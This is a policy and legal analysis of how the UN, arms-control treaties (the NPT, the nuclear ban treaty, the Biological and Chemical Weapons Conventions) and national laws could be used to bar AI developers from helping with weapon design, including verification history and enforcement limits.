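# Prohibiting AI help with weapon design: what the United Nations and governments can enforce on developers

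## What a ban on AI help with weapon design would cover, and who could impose it

Weapon-design assistance is help from an AI system with planning, designing, making or improving a weapon. This help might be an answer to a chemistry question, a proposed protein or a week of unsupervised research by the system. As of December 2026, no treaty mentions such help by name. Treaties do ban some weapons, notably biological and chemical ones. The head of at least one large AI company wants governments to ban the use of AI to make such weapons. The effect of a ban would depend on what it covers and whether the body that imposes it can enforce it on developers, the companies and groups that train AI models and release them or sell access to them.

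AI help with weapon design is different from autonomous weapons, which governments have long discussed in Geneva, though people often confuse the two. An autonomous weapon contains AI that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In design assistance, the AI does its work before the weapon is built, and the finished weapon may contain no computer. An inspector who took apart a chemical shell would find no trace of a chat model that had helped its maker, because any trace would be in the AI developer's records. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line, with one chapter on AI in armed forces and separate chapters on chemical and biological weapons. The two subjects overlap in some cases, such as when a person gets a model to write target-recognition code for an autonomous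 drone. But a developer that sells a chat service usually doesn't know what a customer's question is for, whereas an army that buys an autonomous weapon knows it is buying a weapon.

The most familiar form of design help is a chat model answering questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models can write laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions, according to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Researchers also train specialised software on genetic sequences or proteins, and it predicts or proposes biological designs rather than explaining things in words. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries,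 with nearly as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The review also covers agents, which carry out long chains of tasks by themselves, and laboratories that AI systems help to run.

A ban would be easier to enforce on some AI systems than on others. A company that runs a chat model on its own computers can refuse a request or close an account. A university group that has put a protein tool online for download may never learn who uses it. An agent may take hundreds of steps, most of which look harmless on their own.

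The safety report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI help increases the real-world risk, because making such weapons involves practical obstacles that advice does not remove. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, note that several leading developers recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, which is weaker than finding that they would. The uncertainty is about uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other available sources. Researchers cannot measure uplift directly for a weapon that nobody may lawfully build. A legislator can avoid this problem by forbidding the act of helping, whatever its effect, but must then decide how much help counts.

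### Why the proposals concern weapons already banned

A ban on AI help with all weapon design is not a realistic option, because most weapons are lawful and governments want AI for them. Governments openly design, buy and export artillery, missiles and aircraft. According to Reinhold and colleagues, armed forces mainly expect AI to speed up decisions that draw on large amounts of data and to let weapons operate with less human direction. One American project is meant to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

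The law of war is written on the assumption that states will keep developing weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have accepted it to review every new weapon for legality, which implies that designing weapons is not wrong in itself. Reinhold and colleagues report that, on the prevailing view, this duty does not extend to states outside the Protocol, and the United States is outside it. A government with a large arms industry is unlikely to give up AI in work that it considers lawful and necessary. A ban would also be hard to apply in practice, because much of weapon design is ordinary engineering. A model that refused every question of use to a missile designer would have to refuse many questions from people who build airliners.

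The serious proposals concern weapons that treaties already ban. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes them as agreements "that all countries can support". A year earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would use AI to help uphold the existing ban on biological weapons. NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the pledge.

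This approach is appealing because states have already renounced the weapons it covers, so a ban on AI help would not deny them anything they openly seek. But it leaves out the weapons that cause most deaths in war, and it does not remove the problem of dual-use knowledge, which serves both peaceful and hostile ends. For example, a scientist working on a vaccine may need much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

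### The two nuclear treaties

Nuclear weapons don't fit this scheme well, because some states hold them without breaking any treaty they have joined. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I bars these five from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" and from acting "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or acquire them. Article II bars all other parties from making the weapons and from seeking or receiving help in making them.

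The words "in any way" are broad enough to cover information from an AI system as a form of assistance. But the assistance clause covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. It does not cover help to a terrorist group, or help from one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to another. Article II does not forbid a non-nuclear-weapon state to give design advice to someone else. Article III restricts what such a state may supply, but only for nuclear material and specialised equipment.

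Verification under the treaty (checking, by inspections or other means, that parties comply) also depends on tracking material. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies its safeguards to uranium, plutonium and similar substances in peaceful use, so a conversation with a chat model would not appear in its records. This matters less for nuclear weapons, which nobody can build without such material, than for biological weapons, which involve no substance that is as easy to count.

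The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, which a UN conference adopted in 2017, closes most of these gaps on paper. Its parties promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids, including developing nuclear weapons. "Anyone" includes companies, armed groups and individuals, according to *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* by the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a project that tracks how states behave under the treaty. The Monitor interprets the rule to mean that expert information can be a form of assistance and that a state can break the rule by failing to act. But the help must contribute significantly to the forbidden activity, the activity must be under way or close in time, and the state must know that its conduct would assist the activity in the ordinary course of events.

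Under those conditions, a government that had merely allowed the sale of a general-purpose AI model would probably not be in breach. A government would be much more likely to be in breach if it knew that a particular customer was using a model to design a bomb and let the service continue. No court has tested either case, and this interpretation comes from an organisation and has no legal force of its own.

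The treaty's larger limit is its membership. It had 75 states parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists all nine nuclear-armed states, the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan as outside the treaty. These include the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based. The treaty with the widest wording therefore binds almost none of the governments that could enforce it against a large AI company.

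The members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty have found it easier to agree because the nuclear powers stayed out. Their conference ended on 4 December with a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states take part in review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the latest of these ended without consensus for the third time in a row.

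### What the United Nations can impose

"The UN" could refer to several bodies with very different powers. The United Nations Charter gives every member one vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss disarmament and make recommendations about it. A recommendation on peace and security needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, and states don't have to follow it. The Assembly has more influence when it starts treaty negotiations. It called the conference that produced the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it could call one on AI help with weapon design.

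Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. To use its enforcement powers under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications, and may turn to military action if it considers those inadequate. The Charter does not limit threats to the peace to the acts of states or to particular technologies, so the Council could treat AI help with biological weapons as one. A government could not avoid such an order by arguing that the regulation of its own software companies is a domestic matter, because the Charter's general rule against UN intervention in domestic matters makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

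A Security Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either the United States or China could therefore block a Council rule on AI developers that it opposed.

A treaty conference cannot bind a state that rejects the result, even when it amends a treaty the state has already joined. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every party that is a nuclear-weapon state or sits on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then binds only the parties that ratify it. Two thirds of the parties to the Prohibition Treaty can adopt an amendment, but it too binds only those that accept it. A state can also withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that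 extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues that the existing international instruments on AI all have limited scope, exclusive membership, no enforcement, or some combination of these faults. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees the organisation as at least a coordinator and at most a starting point for enforceable rules. A Chapter VII decision is the only UN instrument that could in principle avoid all of those faults, which is a reason to take the idea seriously despite the veto.

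### From a state's duty to a company's

Even the Security Council addresses its decisions to states. Anthropic and OpenAI are not members of the UN or parties to any treaty, so they cannot break one. A state has to pass a national law, called an implementing law, to turn a treaty duty into a rule for people and companies. Some constitutions give treaties direct effect in national courts, but a prosecutor still generally needs a statute that defines the offence and the penalty.

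The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not expressly require parties to pass such a law, but Article 5 of the Prohibition Treaty does. Each party must take legal, administrative and other measures, including criminal penalties, against forbidden activity by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control. Ireland responded with the *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019*, which creates criminal offences. The Act's definition of a nuclear weapon includes a partly assembled one but excludes a missile or other carrier that can be separated from the warhead, so it does not cover every part of a weapon system that an engineer might want help with.

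According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to adopt national implementation measures*, only Ireland and Niue have laws that expressly cover all the treaty's prohibitions, apply them to companies as well as individuals and set the penalties. Most other parties had older laws that deal with some of the obligations. A ban on AI help could easily be implemented just as incompletely if it were left to parliaments. The Monitor maintains that a state is responsible under international law when a company operating there makes key components for a nuclear weapon. This goes further than the general rule, under which a state is responsible for its own failure to prevent private conduct but usually not for the conduct itself. On either view, the company faces no penalty unless national law provides for one.

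A national law also has to cover the conduct, and AI services cross borders all the time. Suppose that a company based in California runs a model on computers in Finland, and the model helps a user in Brazil to plan an attack in Japan. States claim jurisdiction on several grounds:

- Territory: a state may regulate what happens within its borders. The United States, Finland and Brazil could each point to part of the conduct.
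- Nationality: a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States could rely on this for the company even if all the computers and staff involved were abroad.
- Effects: a state may claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that causes substantial harm at home, as Japan could here. Other governments dispute this ground more often than the rest.

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a country's claim to apply its law to conduct abroad. *Scheme of Bill and TPNW text*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, proposed this for nuclear offences. Certain people, including members of the Defence Forces, would break Irish law if they committed or attempted these offences outside the country, and prosecutors could bring the case anywhere in Ireland. Such laws are harder to enforce than to pass. Japanese police, for example, cannot search a company's office in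 California without American consent. If the company has no staff or property in Japan, the Japanese government has to ask for help or block the service at home.

Penalties can be criminal, administrative or civil. Criminal sanctions, such as prison or a fine, usually require proof of knowledge or intent, which is difficult to establish when a model has answered one bad question among many millions. A regulator or ministry can impose administrative sanctions by fining a company, refusing it a licence or ordering a product off the market, often before anyone is harmed. In a civil case, a court can order the company to pay damages or stop what it is doing, but someone has to sue, and damages normally require an injury. States face weaker consequences. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor judged that Kazakhstan, a party to the Prohibition Treaty, broke the rule on assistance, encouragement or inducement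 in 2024. The treaty directs parties that disagree about such a matter to consult each other.

Any proposed ban, whether it comes from a treaty, a regulator or a company's own terms of use, can be tested with four questions. The first is whether it binds states, developers, users or only those who have agreed to it. The second is what conduct it forbids, including whether a developer breaks it by releasing a model that could help with a weapon or only by knowingly helping someone. The third is how anyone would find a breach. Herzog and colleagues point out that AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments do, so without access to the companies' records, enforcement would depend heavily on what they choose to report. The fourth is what a breach would mean for the developer, which could range from the prosecution of its executives to a diplomatic protest that never reaches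 the company.

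## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

Anthropic's Amodei asked governments to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. The convention has 189 states parties and four further signatories, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Unlike the treaty banning nuclear weapons, it binds the United States, China and Russia, whose governments could regulate the largest AI developers.

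### A ban by purpose

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion. The treaty does not list banned organisms, so whether a germ may be kept depends on its intended use. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government could not justify growing tonnes of it. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

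This approach covers organisms that a list written in 1972 would have missed because nobody had made them yet, including any that an AI system might propose. The parties review the treaty roughly every five years, and in 2011 they agreed that Article I covers artificially created or altered agents "regardless of their origin and method of production". The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) also extends the article to developments in any field of science relevant to the treaty, which would include computing. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, recounts that researchers in the United States have already used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. Those viruses are lawful because they have a peaceful purpose, but the treaty already prohibits designing a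 human virus in the same way for an attack.

It is less clear how early in the work the ban begins. The word "develop" is broad enough to cover a government that uses a model to design a pathogen for an attack, even before anyone grows it. But Article I covers agents and weapons, and a genetic sequence on a disk is only information. The drafters also left research off the list of forbidden acts. A government could have a model work through many pathogen designs, call this research into future threats, and have a defensible case.

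### Whom a party may not help

Under Article III, a party may not transfer the banned agents, weapons or equipment "to any recipient whatsoever", which plainly includes a terrorist or a lone student. It also may not assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them, but this second promise does not mention private persons.

The omission matters for AI because advice from a chat model is assistance, while the ban on transfers concerns physical things. A government that ran its own model and knowingly let it advise another country's weapons programme would clearly breach Article III. If the same model advised a terrorist cell, the government could argue from the plain text that it had not breached that article, even if it had broken other laws. UNODA summarises the duty as a promise not to assist "anyone", but that word does not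 appear in the article.

The parties have partly dealt with this problem. In 2011 they reaffirmed that Article III is comprehensive enough to cover "any recipient whatsoever at the international, national or sub-national levels". Lawyers take such agreements into account when they interpret a treaty, so they can reasonably argue that individuals now fall within the whole article. But Article III uses the word "recipient" in its promise about transfers, and the BWC Review Conference went straight on to call for export controls on transfers. A government accused of tolerating AI advice to a private person could easily reply that the 2011 statement covers only transfers.

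A general-purpose AI model probably does not count as banned equipment, because the equipment must be designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. Software written specifically to plan the spraying of a pathogen might qualify.

The 2011 conference also told parties not to use Article III to restrict the exchange of knowledge and technology for peaceful purposes, which Article X protects. A government that made its developers refuse most biology questions from abroad could expect complaints on this ground, especially from poorer countries that joined partly for scientific cooperation.

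### The duty to prevent

Article IV is the part of the treaty that comes closest to applying to AI companies. It requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of the banned items on its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Each party must do this "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which in practice means passing and enforcing an implementing law.

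If a California developer's model helps a user in Nevada develop a pathogen for an attack, the developer has not broken the convention, which binds only states. The user has very likely committed a crime under American law. The United States has not necessarily breached Article IV, because lawyers usually read a duty to prevent as a duty to make a serious effort, and some criminals will succeed anyway. As under the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the case against the government would be much stronger if officials had known of the help and let it continue.

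If the user is in Portugal, the Portuguese government must prevent them from developing a biological weapon, but it has little control over an AI company in California. The United States can regulate the company, but its duty may not extend to a pathogen grown in Portugal. Article III may not apply either, because the user is a private person. The best argument for holding the United States responsible is that the design work took place on American computers and was itself part of developing the weapon. No court has ruled on this argument, which is weak for a single answer to a technical question but much stronger for an AI agent that spends a week designing a pathogen.

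Article IV also doesn't list assistance among the things states must prevent. A country could outlaw making biological weapons without creating a separate offence of helping someone else make them, although most legal systems punish accomplices who know what they are helping with. The Security Council addressed part of the gap in 2004, when resolution 1540 required states to act against private groups seeking such weapons.

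Even where the duty clearly applies, the treaty gives no standard for what is "necessary". One government might decide it has to test every powerful model before release, another might decide its ordinary criminal law is enough, and both could report that they comply.

### Complaints without investigators

A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia did both in 2022, making allegations about American-supported biological laboratories in Ukraine. CBW Events (2022), a series of reports on treaty meetings, records that the consultative meeting ended without consensus and that the Council rejected Russia's draft resolution for an investigation. It adds that experts familiar with peaceful research saw nothing in the published material that was inconsistent with such research. The outcome seems reasonable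 in this case, but the procedure is weak because any permanent member of the Council could veto an investigation of itself or of a company it wanted to protect.

The parties also exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, which nobody checks. According to NTI, these include data on high-security laboratories, and a state can submit a form saying that it has nothing to declare. The reports also cover matters such as disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes, but none of the forms covers AI models.

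Governments spent years trying to add inspections to the convention. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate them. The contents list of the group's 1999 draft verification protocol includes declarations, procedures for clarifying doubts, and a permanent organisation (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1999). The organisation's inspectors would have visited declared sites regularly and investigated suspicious ones, according to Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention*. By early 2001 the negotiators still disagreed about export controls and how extensive visits should be. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text that spring.

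The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheater, who could hide illegal work inside a legal facility. He also argued that they would expose secrets of American biodefence and of drug and biotechnology companies, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. The first two objections are in tension, since inspections tough enough to catch cheaters would also expose more secrets. The talks collapsed, and that December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The proposal failed, but the group has not negotiated since.

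Mahley's first objection had some merit. The same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, and an observer cannot immediately tell which is happening (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Some experts on the treaty now doubt that true verification is possible. CEPA notes that early control efforts even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow biological agents. Iraq was a practical test in the 1990s. UN inspectors had far more power there than the protocol would have given anyone, and they visited the Al Hakam plant, which Iraq described as an animal feed factory. Iraq did not admit to an offensive programme until 1995.

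Defensive work makes this harder, because defenders have to study attacks. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to understand the threat. American officials considered the work lawful, but some arms control experts thought it broke Article I, which bans the weapons themselves and makes no express exception for defence.

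An AI company's records might be easier to interpret than a fermenter, because a user who spends hours with a chat model may explain, perhaps carelessly, what the work is for. But a user can also lie, and the treaty gives no outsider the right to read the conversation. The failed protocol would not have granted that right either. In 2001, its designers were thinking about inspecting laboratories and production plants, not data centres.

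### The Soviet programme

The best evidence on what an unverified ban can achieve comes from the Soviet Union. It was one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with Britain and the United States, yet it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

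In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and repeated that explanation when the United States asked. In the 1990s, more than a decade later, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

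Western governments had long been suspicious, but they learned the scale of the Soviet programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States. The visits stopped within a few years, and no one punished the Soviet state under the treaty.

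For nearly twenty years the ban failed to stop the Soviet Union, one of its own sponsors. But because of the ban, the Soviet government had to hide the programme and lie about it, and could not openly threaten anyone with the weapons. Visits also had some value. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had believed that the Americans were cheating too, but he toured American sites in December 1991 and came away convinced that they had stopped.

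The Soviet case is weak evidence about whether AI companies would obey a ban, because the Soviet Union was a government deliberately breaking its promise, whereas a commercial developer usually has no wish to see its product used in an attack. It is better evidence about governments, which might, for example, have a military laboratory secretly train its own model for weapons work. Biopreparat needed large buildings, many employees and industrial equipment, and it still took defectors to reveal its purpose. A secret design project that relied on AI could be much smaller, at least until someone had to make and test the result.

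### The working group and its deadline

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention. Its mandate covers seven topics, including scientific developments, national implementation, and compliance and verification. It may propose legally binding measures, but it decides by consensus, so any party can block its recommendations. The parties gave it fifteen days of meetings a year and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

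The BWC Working Group did not finish its work. The chairman's October 2025 text, *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), suggests that any agreement will probably be modest. Its recommendations on science encourage voluntary codes of conduct and voluntary efforts to foresee misuse. The item most relevant to AI companies advises states to "take into account national circumstances" when developing measures against the misuse of biology arising from "emerging and converging technologies". Such measures could include rules for developers, but the draft leaves that to each government, and the science recommendations do not mention AI by name.

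The draft also proposed a new working group to develop measures on compliance and verification, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years. The December 2025 session ended without agreement on the report. The annual meeting of the parties that followed was scheduled for three days but lasted only one because Russia blocked the agenda.

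The parties scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress in August on how a new mechanism for reviewing science would report to the parties. They remained divided over transfer controls. Some states wanted easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse transfers that might contribute to weapons. This dispute bears on AI because limiting who may use a powerful biological model also restricts access to expertise.

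The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and any way to verify compliance. The delegates were discussing mechanisms for the first two, but only "a path towards" stronger compliance and verification, in the words of Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Guterres urged them to agree on a report that week so that the review conference in 2027 could adopt it. Even if they succeed, the result will be more advice and negotiation, without inspections of laboratories or AI companies.

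### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump pledged to the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The pledge surprised people who follow the treaty, because American governments had resisted verification proposals since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

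Trump proposed using AI to monitor compliance with the treaty, which would not itself regulate AI. A working system might search scientific papers and trade data for signs of a secret weapons programme. It would not reveal what users ask a commercial chat model unless the developer handed over its records, which Trump did not propose.

Very little followed. The United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session, but it held a lunchtime event at which Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his speech and did not connect it with AI. The Trench reports that the speakers avoided questions about how to establish that such a system worked. The United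 States does not appear to have published a detailed plan for verification since.

Partly out of fear of AI-enabled attacks, the administration has since revived domestic biosecurity work it had cut, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described an international "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons when Trump met China's President Xi Jinping in September 2026.

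Fluegel had argued that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and not worry too much about its technical content. The United States might, for instance, supply AI tools to help poorer countries with their reports and biomedical research. This was sensible, given how rarely an American president shows interest in the convention. But better reports from cooperative governments would do little to expose a government that had something to hide.

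### What the ban is worth without detection

The case for using the convention against AI help with biological weapons starts with its breadth. Almost every country has accepted that these weapons are illegal, however they are made, so a government that wants to regulate developers does not have to argue that point again and can cite Article IV as a reason to legislate. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, goes further and calls demands for an international AI agreement premature. He prefers to amend existing treaties, and notes that AI does not remove the practical difficulties of using biological weapons or the risk that a disease will spread back to the attacker.

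Lewis also points out that rules on missile exports can refer to range and payload, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to write a similar threshold into a new agreement and have it last. The convention avoids this problem by banning activities according to their purpose. However, someone then has to find out what the purpose was, and the convention doesn't provide anyone to do that.

This is the basis of the sceptical view. Fluegel describes the convention as essentially a "gentleman's agreement", and an AI developer is not a party to it. The convention does not require a developer to keep records of its users' conversations, search them or show them to anyone. The developer's government may be in breach if it tolerates help to attackers, but other governments would struggle to learn of the breach, let alone prove it.

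The sceptics seem right about enforcement, but the ban still has some value. It gives any government that wants to control developers all the justification it needs, though it does almost nothing to compel a government that doesn't. The parties could at least make the duty clearer. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, yet review conferences have declared by consensus that it effectively bans their use, and no parliament had to ratify these declarations. The 2027 conference could declare in the same way that Article III covers assistance to private persons and that Article IV requires states to prevent AI systems from giving such help. This would remove the best legal excuses for inaction, but every party present would have to agree, and the convention would still lack inspectors like those of the chemical weapons treaty.

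## The Chemical Weapons Convention: how a treaty reaches private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 states parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Unlike the biological treaty, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most of their routine visits are to ordinary chemical plants, many of them privately owned, which makes the convention the most obvious model for a treaty meant to reach AI companies.

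Under Article I, a member state may never develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids. Unlike the ban on assistance in the Biological Weapons Convention, this one plainly covers help to private persons, such as a customer of an AI company.

As in the biological treaty, the ban depends on purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is meant for industry, research, medicine or another permitted use, and the amount fits that use.

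### From the treaty to the company

The treaty binds companies through Article VII. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, each party must forbid "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory", which includes companies, from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and must pass criminal laws to that effect. Each party must also apply those laws to its nationals abroad, but this duty covers only natural persons (human beings), so the treaty does not oblige a state to prosecute a company for what it does overseas.

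Some countries went further. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 also covers what companies incorporated in the United Kingdom do abroad, and the maximum sentence for developing a chemical weapon is life imprisonment. American law makes it a crime to knowingly assist another person "in any way" to make a chemical weapon. If the managers of a California developer knew that a customer was using their model to make nerve agent and kept the account open, prosecutors could charge them under this law.

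The OPCW (2025) counted 166 parties that had reported implementing laws, and 130 of them had laws covering all the basic measures. The convention's other 27 parties had passed no law or had not reported one. This record is far better than that of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, though it took almost three decades to reach.

### Lists, declarations and inspections

Criminal law mostly works after someone has done something wrong. To detect violations earlier, the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine what companies must report and how closely inspectors look at them. Whether a chemical is banned depends on its purpose rather than its schedule.

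Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The system also covers plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because a company could convert some of these plants to weapons production.

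National governments collect the information. An OPCW checklist for legislators specifies that national law must make people and companies report whatever the government needs for its declarations. In Britain this involves about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Companies, universities and individuals must answer the department's questions and let inspectors in. Anyone who wants to make, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical generally needs a licence, and eleven organisations received one in 2025. The OPCW inspected five British sites that year, and at one of them it took samples to check that the plant was doing what its owner had declared. The inspections left no unresolved issues.

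By 2013, 80 countries had declared 5,382 industrial sites. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). If the number of sites has not changed much, inspectors would need more than 25 years to visit each one once at the 2025 rate, although they visit the riskier plants more often. Inspectors also give advance notice, which India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists as at least 24 hours for a Schedule 1 site, 48 hours for Schedule 2 and 120 hours for the rest. A company could hide something as small as a flask in 120 hours, but probably not a production line.

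In 2018, inspectors recorded issues that needed further attention at 13 industry inspections, according to the OPCW (2019). Most of these issues probably involved paperwork, since a company secretly making nerve agent is unlikely to declare the building where it does so.

The treaty's stronger tool for undeclared sites is the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one at short notice, anywhere in another party's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No party requested one in the treaty's first 27 years. Governments may fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return, or that inspectors would find nothing and embarrass the accuser. Governments could likewise leave a strong inspection power in an AI treaty unused.

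The trade rules may have done more to spread the system. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, according to the United Nations, so a chemical company has a commercial reason to want its government to join.

### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023. The OPCW verified the destruction of these weapons and the destruction or conversion of 97 former weapons plants (OPCW, 2025).

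The system has done much worse with states that lied. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules because the world needs it for clean water, but using it as a weapon is illegal.

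At first a joint team from the UN and the OPCW identified the attackers. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council in 2017. In 2018 the treaty's parties voted 82 to 24 to give the job to the OPCW itself, which set up the Investigation and Identification Team. In its fifth report, in January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

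In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first such suspension of any member. President Assad's government still did not fully disclose its chemical weapons programme. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the new authorities have given inspectors much better access. By March 2026 the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 gaps it had found in Syria's declarations, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). By then the Executive Council had adopted a decision on reinstating Syria's rights, which 66 states co-sponsored (Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts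 Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026)).

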